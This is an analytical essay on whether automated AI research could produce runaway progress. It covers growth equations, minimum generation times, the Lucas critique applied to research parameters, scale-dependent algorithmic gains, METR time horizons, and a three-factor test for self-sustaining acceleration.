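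The way a laboratory divides its chips could reveal the later bottleneck before progress slows. Suppose it starts by using half of them to run AI researchers and half for experiments. The AI researchers then become ten times as efficient, while experiments need as much computing power as before. If ρ is −1, the laboratory gets the most research by using 76 percent of its chips for experiments. The best share is 66 percent if ρ is −0.4, 60 percent if it is −0.2 and still 50 percent if it is 0. At Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, it is only 3 percent. A steady even split could also mean that the computing power needed for experiments was falling as fast as that needed for AI researchers, but then there would be no ceiling either.

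Outsiders can't yet run this check, because laboratories seldom publish how they divide their chips.

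## The time each round of improvement takes

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for its next model, a delay the Jones equation ignores. In the equation, a better algorithm speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model built around the algorithm before that model can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is largely about this delay. Ord uses "generation time" for the time between an AI system and the improved system it helped to build. He argues that growth models without a generation time reach infinity far too easily.

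### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Ord begins with the continuous equations and asks what they need in order to reach infinity. Write f(A) for the amount by which A rises per year when its level is A. Adding up the time that each small gain takes, as for the Jones equation, gives a total time to infinity of

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) stays above zero and this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) is a power of A, as in the Jones equation on fixed computing power, every exponent above 1 satisfies it. In models that use only power laws, all growth faster than exponential therefore becomes infinite at a finite time.

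In a power law with an exponent above 1, the doubling times have a finite sum, but this isn't true of every equation in which growth accelerates. Suppose f(A) is A × log A, as in Ord's example of AI researchers who learn a little from one another. The growth rate then rises by the same amount with every doubling, so successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on. These times have no finite sum, though the total grows very slowly. The first million doublings take only about 14 years.

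If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it squares itself in equal periods. Starting at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten periods it has 309 digits. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is always finite. Ray Kurzweil is the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", but according to Ord he preferred this equation to the ones that reach infinity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

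The roboticist Hans Moravec had already looked for the border between exponential progress and progress that reaches infinity in a finite time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. Progress is exponential if that power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches infinity in a finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. The second result surprised Moravec, who had not expected a singularity in that range.

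*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) locates the border between growth that becomes infinite in finite time and growth that doesn't. If A increases at a rate equal to A times its logarithm, it stays finite, but if the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite in finite time. A also stays finite if the rate is A times its logarithm times the logarithm of that logarithm, or if another layer of logarithm is added. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes A infinite in finite time.

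The zone between exponential growth and infinity is narrow in continuous equations. Ord says he would have treated it as a footnote, since a little duplicated effort could push growth out of it. The zone is much wider when progress comes in rounds.

### Rounds that get shorter

Most feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 meters from a loudspeaker, the feedback howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, when the sound reaches the microphone again. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

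Suppose A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per unit of time. It then reaches infinity after one unit. If growth instead comes in rounds that each take one unit and add A² at the end, A is only 2 after the first round. It is 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many rounds can have ended by then and each adds a finite amount. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, which requires the length of a round to shrink toward zero.

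Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described how each round of improvement could shorten the next. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that it would halve in two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and that cheaper computing would then buy still more artificial ones. In Ord's simplified version, faster chips speed up the researchers who design the next chips. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

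The date at which Solomonoff's model reached infinity depended on spending. If the annual budget could buy, at the starting price, computing equivalent to the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. He did not take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since past price falls had required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. For the case with a tenth of the budget, he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold.

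A minimum round length prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. If no round can be shorter than one month, the fifth ends at 23.5 months and the sixth at 24.5, so only five are complete by month 24. If A doubles each round, it has risen 32-fold by then and doubles every month afterwards.

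Ord proves more generally that growth in rounds reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the sum of the gains is infinite. If the nth round takes 1/n of a month, A stays finite on every date, however much each round adds. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a month, A becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

That last case also shows that whether A becomes infinite tells a forecaster little about how fast it grows. A becomes infinite after about 100 months, but after 90 months it has gained only about 225. In the example with a one-month minimum, A never becomes infinite, yet after 90 months it has doubled 71 times.

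Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reached the same conclusion with a continuous equation that includes a delay. In their model, ideas get harder to find as soon as A rises, but AI researchers benefit from the rise only after a fixed time. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time. With r at about 1.39 and A initially doubling every 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay and the same starting growth rate, A has risen only about tenfold by then.

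Even with the delay, growth is very fast. In the long run, the total number of times A has doubled will itself double about every 6.4 months. If A had doubled 10 times by some date, it would have doubled about 40 times a little over a year later. The proof does not cover systems in which some improvements help immediately.

### How short could a round get?

How long each round takes depends on what is being improved. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, which come mainly from training new models. Chip production has the longest, because companies have to build factories. Ord's examples range from seconds for better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

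He doubts that the fastest loops could sustain runaway improvement on their own. An AI system could repeatedly redesign its own scaffolding, but if the model inside never changed, the gains would soon run out. Slower loops could speed up greatly but still need some minimum time for each improvement. This seems likely, but it is a judgment, and nobody has measured the minimum.

Training is the delay that forecasters have studied most. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. A laboratory can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to make a better model or to train an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's median estimate was that software had to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, which corresponds to e = 0.2. Using one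 more doubling to speed up training raises the total to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

The delay from retraining matters more if full automation arrives before laboratories have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reached infinity after about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it took 10 months if the first run lasted 30 days and 16 months if it lasted 100. Neither version sets a minimum length for training, so retraining delays the infinity but doesn't prevent it. Forethought also left out improvements that need no retraining, such as cheaper ways of running a model, so progress could be faster than in the simulations.

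Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop when runs reach around nine months, probably by about 2027. Beyond that length, a company would do better to wait and start a shorter run with better chips and algorithms.

The limit on the length of a training run depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, a combined growth rate of 1.4 a year. Dividing 12 months by 1.4 gives 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month. Automation would therefore give laboratories a reason to shorten their runs, but it would not let them make the runs arbitrarily short.

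Release dates may make rounds of improvement look much shorter than they are. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. *Five models in three months*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni and so not strong evidence, describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If the post is right, about fourteen months passed between base models, and the releases in between came from further work on older ones.

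A six-week interval may still be a real round of improvement, because further training can make a model better at research, but it covers only part of the loop. Laboratories also use models internally before releasing them, so even the interval between base models is only a rough guide. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for the initial training on large amounts of data and for the later reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

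### Four phases

If there is a minimum generation time, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. In the first, people do the research, A grows exponentially at its usual rate, and a trend line is a reasonable forecast.

As AI systems take over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. A hyperbola could fit this second phase well, especially if each round is shorter than the last by the same percentage. But the growth rate rises more slowly as the rounds approach their minimum length, so a hyperbola fitted to the early part of the phase will start to overestimate growth before the phase ends.

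In the third phase, the rounds have stopped getting shorter and growth is exponential again, but much faster. To forecast it, a forecaster needs to know how long a round takes and how much A gains from each one. If each round takes a month and doubles A, A rises about 4,000-fold a year. Finally, A approaches a ceiling, and an S-curve replaces the exponential. If the ceiling were 40 doublings above the start, A would reach it in less than five years in the example with the one-month minimum, or somewhat later if progress slowed on the way up.

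The third phase is exponential only if every round multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord assumes for illustration. In the model of Li and colleagues, the delay is fixed, but growth keeps speeding up if r is above 1 because each new generation of researchers gains more in productivity than it loses to harder problems. If r is below 1, growth slows. A minimum generation time therefore prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time, but a forecaster still needs r to know whether growth will speed up or slow down.

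### What measurements can't settle

Ord's most damaging result for forecasters, which follows from the blow-up condition, is that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion (growth to infinity) without an assumption about the form of the equation. Suppose a laboratory measures f(A) perfectly while A rises a thousandfold. That rise takes a finite time, whatever values the laboratory records. Whether the total time to infinity is finite depends entirely on f(A) at higher levels, which nobody has measured.

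The same problem arises with rounds of improvement. The schedule with a one-month minimum per round and the schedule without one are identical for the first 22.5 months, but the schedule without a minimum reaches infinity six weeks later.

Rising growth rates don't show that A will become infinite in finite time either. Suppose A grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite on every date. A forecaster who knows only power laws will predict an infinity from the same three months of growth.

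This weakens elasticity tests. If f(A) is a power law, an elasticity above 1 means that A becomes infinite in finite time. If f(A) is A × log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A (using natural logarithms), which is about 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when it is a million. The elasticity stays above 1 as A grows, but A never becomes infinite. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish this case from a power law with an exponent of 1.07, in which A does become infinite.

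Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could fall. That seems right, but elasticity tests are more useful for ordinary forecasts, because the time A takes to rise a thousandfold from its present level depends only on f(A) within that range. An elasticity measured over the last tenfold rise is a fair guide to the next tenfold rise if the rounds aren't about to reach their minimum length, and a progressively worse guide to later ones.

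Even a forecaster who knows the candidate equations may have to wait a long time to tell which is right. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting pace, and has to choose between steady exponential growth and acceleration of a known strength. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs about nine improvements to get the error rate down to 5 percent, by which time only 9 percent of the expected time to infinity is left. If each improvement adds just 1 percent to A, the observer needs about 130, and around 60 percent of the time is left. Real observers know much less, and improvements at a laboratory vary in size.

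A test for acceleration could also miss a dangerous change. Ord points out that automation might make AI research ten times faster but then not speed it up any further. An elasticity test would show nothing unusual after the jump, because growth would still be exponential. Yet safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. If efficiency had been doubling every nine months, it would now double every 27 days and rise about tenfold during a three-month training run.

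## Whether relationships measured under human research carry over to machine research

Forecasters took their values of λ and β from research that people did. In the 1970s, economists learned that forecasts can go badly wrong when the conditions behind a measured relationship change.

Robert Lucas gave the best-known version of the warning in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), though he acknowledged that the idea was not entirely his own. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains that a measured relationship between two economic quantities may not persist once policymakers adopt a policy that exploits it.

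Lucas was building on an argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps about inflation and unemployment. In 1961 American unemployment was 6.7 percent and prices rose by about 1 percent. By 1969 unemployment was down to 3.5 percent and inflation was up to about 5.5 percent. It looked as if a government could buy jobs by accepting inflation. But the bargain worked only while inflation took people by surprise. If prices rise by 5 percent and workers expected 1 percent, wages lag behind, labor is cheap and companies hire. Once workers expect 5 percent, they ask for raises to match, so the extra jobs disappear and the inflation stays. In 1975 the United States had 8.5 percent unemployment and 9 percent inflation, which was nowhere near the old curve. (Keynesian economists replied that expensive oil explained much of this, so the example is less clean than it looks.)

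Lucas's remedy was to model the things that a policy leaves alone, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and to let behavior respond. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applies this approach to two existing models of the American economy. In its simulations, people's expectations change whenever the rule for money growth changes.

Modellers of automated research can claim to follow the same advice. A trend line for AI progress resembles the old inflation curve, since it has no term for who does the research. A growth model replaces human labor with AI labor and keeps only λ and β fixed. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that a unit of effort has the same effect on progress whatever it consists of. They openly acknowledge that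 they need this assumption to predict what machines will achieve from data about people.

In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's remedy is open to the same critique. People who think ahead will have expected that the policy might change, so even data from before the change partly reflect the new policy. AI laboratories have expected automation for years. If they bought some of their chips in 2023 and 2024 for future AI researchers to use, those purchases overstate how much computing power human research needed.

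### Are λ and β properties of research or of researchers?

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, which depends on how researchers organize themselves. Rival laboratories repeat one another's work when they keep results secret, and such secrecy may be getting more common. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may be able to keep its algorithmic innovations from the rest of the industry. Thousands of copies of one AI system could raise λ by sharing everything they learn, but they might also lower it by all thinking of the same experiment.

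Either change could determine whether growth speeds up and how quickly. With λ at 0.8, β at 0.6 and a starting growth rate of 1.00 a year, efficiency becomes infinite after five years. It takes two and a half years if λ is 1, and growth never speeds up if λ is 0.6.

The case that β will stay the same is stronger. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that this growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing people with machines can't get rid of it. As evidence that ideas get harder to find, he cites an 18-fold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, and a fall in the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

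Drug companies have already automated part of their research. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make hundreds of times as many compounds a year, yet the number of drugs developed per dollar kept falling. That supports Thorstad, though tighter regulation also made drugs more expensive to develop, so harder problems can't explain the whole decline.

Thorstad concedes that some of the decline comes from the researchers. As knowledge accumulates, people need longer to learn what is already known, and AI systems have much less trouble with this. If this learning burden accounts for a third of a measured β of 0.6, then β for AI researchers is 0.4, and the five-year runaway again takes two and a half years.

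The closest thing to a direct comparison suggests a shift in the opposite direction. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which volunteers had already spent a lot of effort. For people, each 1 percent of extra speed cost roughly $2,500 in labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. If diminishing returns depended only on the problem, they should have set in at about the same rate for people and agents. The evidence is thin, because the agents' curve comes from one run by a system of fixed ability, and a more capable successor might have kept making progress.

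The simplest way to measure r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works only if both rates are steady. Automation can make this method unreliable even if λ and β stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect efficiency to keep growing steadily if recursive self-improvement occurs.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6 again, effort growing at 0.75 a year and efficiency at 1.00, the method gives the correct r of 1.33. If AI labor suddenly doubles the growth rate of effort to 1.5, efficiency is still growing at 1.00 on the first day, so the method gives 0.67. The estimate recovers to about 1.0 after a year and 1.2 after two. A forecaster who trusted the first estimate would conclude that automation had pushed r below 1, even though r hadn't changed.

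### Better researchers, not just more of them

Most of these models treat a doubling of efficiency as twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. This avoids having to measure intelligence, and the simplification was harmless for human research because the average scientist's ability changes little from one decade to the next. But for the same reason, historical data contain almost no information about what happens when every researcher becomes more able.

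Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to put ability into the equation. They count the effective number of AI researchers as

K × C^γ

where K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers (not the computing power for experiments, as in the CES function), C is capability and γ (gamma) is the value of extra capability relative to extra copies. They measure C with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. Figures they take from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imply that one more point on the index is worth 16 to 35 percent more researchers. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points, so it would make each AI researcher worth two to four of the old ones.

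A model that counts only numbers allows a factor of two for the same doubling, which puts it at the bottom of this range. If a doubling of efficiency gives q doublings of effective research labor, the excess exponent is

e = q × λ − β

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, raising q from 1 to 2 raises e from 0.2 to 1.0. The runaway then takes one year instead of five.

The one-year figure deserves little weight. The estimate of γ comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models, all now old. The formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Ten thousand competent mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would, in which case the formula understates the value of ability. It could also overstate that value, since a brilliant researcher is no more useful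 than an average one while waiting for an experiment to finish.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

Growth models usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this by looking for the individual improvements behind an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

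Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

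Most of the missing progress seems to depend on size. Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, multiplies that gain by 3.7. Everything else multiplies it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues considered, total progress since 2012 may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

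Cunningham and colleagues say this shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the training runs of 2023 used up to a million times as much computing power as the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Their study also leaves out everything since 2023, including most of the progress in reinforcement learning. But if their results are even roughly right, the growth rate of efficiency has no single value, because it depends on the model used as the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers with a feature called mixture of experts improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Any estimate of r that divides by research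 effort therefore also depends on the choice of baseline.

An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much this could matter after automation. Forecasters normally take capability, C, to be algorithmic efficiency times training computing power, T. The appendix considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Suppose T stays fixed at 100.

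| A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

Under the alternative formula, capability stops at 10,000 however much algorithms (A) improve. But both formulas fit the historical record equally well if computing power (T) always stayed ahead of algorithms while people did the research. They diverge only when A overtakes T, which runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips would cause.

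In the five-year example, efficiency rises a hundredfold in the first three years. If the chips allowed no more than that, the AI researchers would stop improving then, two years before the model reaches infinity. Further progress would depend on buying more chips, though each purchase would have a larger effect than before. Because better algorithms would already be available, doubling T would quadruple C.

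A complete stop in progress is only an illustration. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage shrank in smaller runs but didn't vanish, so better algorithms would probably still bring some gains if computing power stayed fixed.

### Algorithms found because computing power was growing

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias toward large scale arose because researchers' computing power kept growing, which led them to algorithms that work well in large runs. A laboratory that expects to have ten times as many chips in two years has little reason to look for a method that works only with the number it has today. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. Economists call this kind of response to incentives directed technical change.

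Agriculture is the classic case. The economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan compared the United States, where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, with Japan, where land was scarce and workers were plentiful. American inventors concentrated on machines that let one person farm more land. Japanese researchers bred rice that yielded more per acre when fertilized. Someone who had studied only American farming might have concluded that agricultural progress requires a lot of land.

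Progress on NanoGPT suggests that something similar is possible in AI. Volunteers compete to train the model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight chips, and within a year of May 2024 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. That is a 15-fold gain at small scale in one year, compared with the 20-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for more than a decade. The comparison overstates the volunteers' progress, since they were minimizing time on particular chips and some of their tricks would not transfer to other models. It still suggests that small-scale progress was slow partly because few people were working on it.

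So skeptics are wrong to treat scale bias as a permanent law, just as optimists are wrong to treat r as one. It is still unclear how far redirected research could go. The best algorithms for large training runs may look mediocre in small ones, as the transformer did, and Gundlach and colleagues add that some might even hurt performance there. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore become very good at making small models without ever discovering the algorithms that work best at large scale.

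### Measures that reach infinity on their own

A forecaster also has to choose what to measure, and some measures of capability go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines.

Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and this share falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent over ten months. The average number of tasks between failures is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 50 after eight, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This curve is almost exactly the hyperbola that von Foerster's group fitted to world population, yet all that has happened is that the system has stopped making mistakes on a particular set of tasks. The infinity disappears if we measure the failure rate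 instead, just as the infinity at the event horizon in Schwarzschild's coordinates disappears in other coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. If a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the length of task it can finish half the time is 0.69 divided by that chance. A chance of one in a thousand gives a horizon of about eleven and a half hours, one in ten thousand gives a horizon ten times as long, and zero gives an infinite horizon. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a system with an infinite horizon might still be worse than a person at learning on the job or having original ideas, because METR's tasks don't test for these. An infinite horizon wouldn't necessarily make research faster either, since it measures how long an AI system can keep working, not how quickly it works.

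This matters because forecasters have used the horizon to predict when AI will automate research. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, explains that one of the two methods behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, extends METR's figures for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. A forecaster who thinks the trend is speeding up might assume that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days. AI systems might reach that point on schedule without being able to do all AI research.

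In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours.

When a system passes almost every task in a test, its score depends on a handful of failures. If it passes all of 100 tasks, its measured time between failures is infinite. But a system with a true failure rate of 3 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100, and it averages only 33 tasks between failures. A steep rise in the horizon could therefore mean either that AI was improving faster or that METR was running out of hard tasks. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, but it needs human times to compare the AI systems with, and these tasks take people days or weeks.

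Changing the scale doesn't always remove an infinity. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too. Converting time between failures into a percentage removes the infinity only because the percentage can't exceed 100. Before relying on a predicted singularity, a forecaster should check whether the measure has a natural ceiling when expressed another way.

### Linear gains from exponential inputs

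Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it also raises the question of scale. He cites a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. Chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. If exponential growth in inputs produces only linear gains, even exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow far faster than exponentially.

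*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating therefore rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially, by a third every year. Nothing about chess makes either description of its progress more correct.

Thorstad is right that performance grows more slowly than the inputs, but the shortfall is small when performance is measured by the odds of winning. When Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, they counted 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, and 99 points multiply the odds by about 1.8.

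Thorstad expected this kind of reply. He invited his opponents to produce a measure that does rise exponentially and to explain why it should matter for designing AI systems. METR's time horizon, published the following year, rises exponentially, but its relevance to designing AI systems is unclear.

A growth model can avoid the dispute because it needs no scale of intelligence. It depends on how much research labor a doubling of computing power or efficiency adds, and labor can be measured in researchers. The Epoch index, for example, gains about 4.5 points with every doubling of training computing power, which is the pattern Thorstad describes. If each point is equivalent to having 16 to 35 percent more researchers, research labor still grows at least roughly in proportion to computing power. If each point were equivalent to only 5 percent more, a doubling would add about 25 percent to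 research labor, and with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, progress on fixed computing power would slow down. Thorstad's argument is therefore about the value of γ, which nobody has measured well.

### What is likely to survive automation

The tendency for ideas to get harder to find (β > 0) is the relationship most likely to carry over to machine research. It has held in medicine, farming and chipmaking through large changes in tools and funding, and AI systems will start from the same remaining problems as human researchers would. The exact value of β is less likely to carry over, because it partly reflects human learning and because METR's agents ran out of improvements sooner than people did.

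I expect λ to change, since it depends on how researchers share work and how differently they think. But it can't exceed 1, so forecasters can work out the fastest case. The constant δ, the productivity of a single researcher, will almost certainly change too. This change matters less, because it affects only the starting pace, which a laboratory could measure soon after automation.

The least trustworthy parameters are how much research labor a gain in efficiency provides and how much a better algorithm helps when computing power stays fixed. This is because people never did AI research with colleagues who became noticeably more able every few months, and the leading laboratories have had more chips almost every year. A laboratory could start to measure both parameters by giving successive AI systems the same research problem and the same limited stock of chips, and recording how much further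 each one got.

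## Measuring whether the feedback sustains itself

Until laboratories run comparisons like that, forecasters must use the figures available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, uses such figures to test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. By their rough numbers, AI research had not reached that point. Two months later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is compatible with that finding.

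### Three factors around the loop

Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop. Progress speeds up unaided if

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

As before, r is the returns to research, and ε (epsilon) denotes an elasticity. ε(R,C) is the percentage by which research effort, R, rises when AI capability, C, rises by 1 percent. ε(C,A) is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent.

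The test follows from the Jones equation. With staff and chips fixed, the exponent on A becomes 1 − β + λ × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A), and growth speeds up if this exponent is above 1. Since r is λ ÷ β, that happens when r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) is above 1. The product ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) corresponds to q, the number of doublings of research labor that one doubling of efficiency provides.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They calculate the growth of effort from the growth of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, weighting each by its share of the research budget. A company minimizing its costs will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same amount of progress, so each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Staff and chips have both roughly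 tripled each year, so effort has too. Efficiency has also tripled each year, which gives an r of 1.

For ε(C,A) they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that one more point multiplies capability by about 2.7. Comparing models on this scale gives an elasticity of capability to training computing power of about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more computing power does, so ε(C,A) is also 6.5. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because a different scale would raise one factor and lower the other in proportion. The assumption about algorithms is less safe, because it fails if algorithms improve faster for large training runs than for small ones.

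The remaining term, ε(R,C), is roughly the percentage rise in research effort from one more ECI point. Hardly anyone has evidence on it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. If r is 1, it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

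A rough calculation supports this threshold. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, effort roughly doubles too, and when r is 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. Multiplying the three factors gives about 0.56.

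### How little it takes to reverse the result

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they list several other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold under each estimate if research effort still tripled every year. They calculated only the threefold row; the other rows are arithmetic on the figures they list.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
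|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, used in the test | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of training, newer estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9 percent per point is more than enough, and AI research would already be in a self-sustaining acceleration. That estimate is relevant because it covers all stages of training and is more recent than the threefold one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test of the loop, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. They have in the bottom two rows, but not in the top two.

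The fourfold gain is also doubtful, but its likely errors are in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very probably too high. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The fourfold figure also comes from users of Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the difference between two other models.

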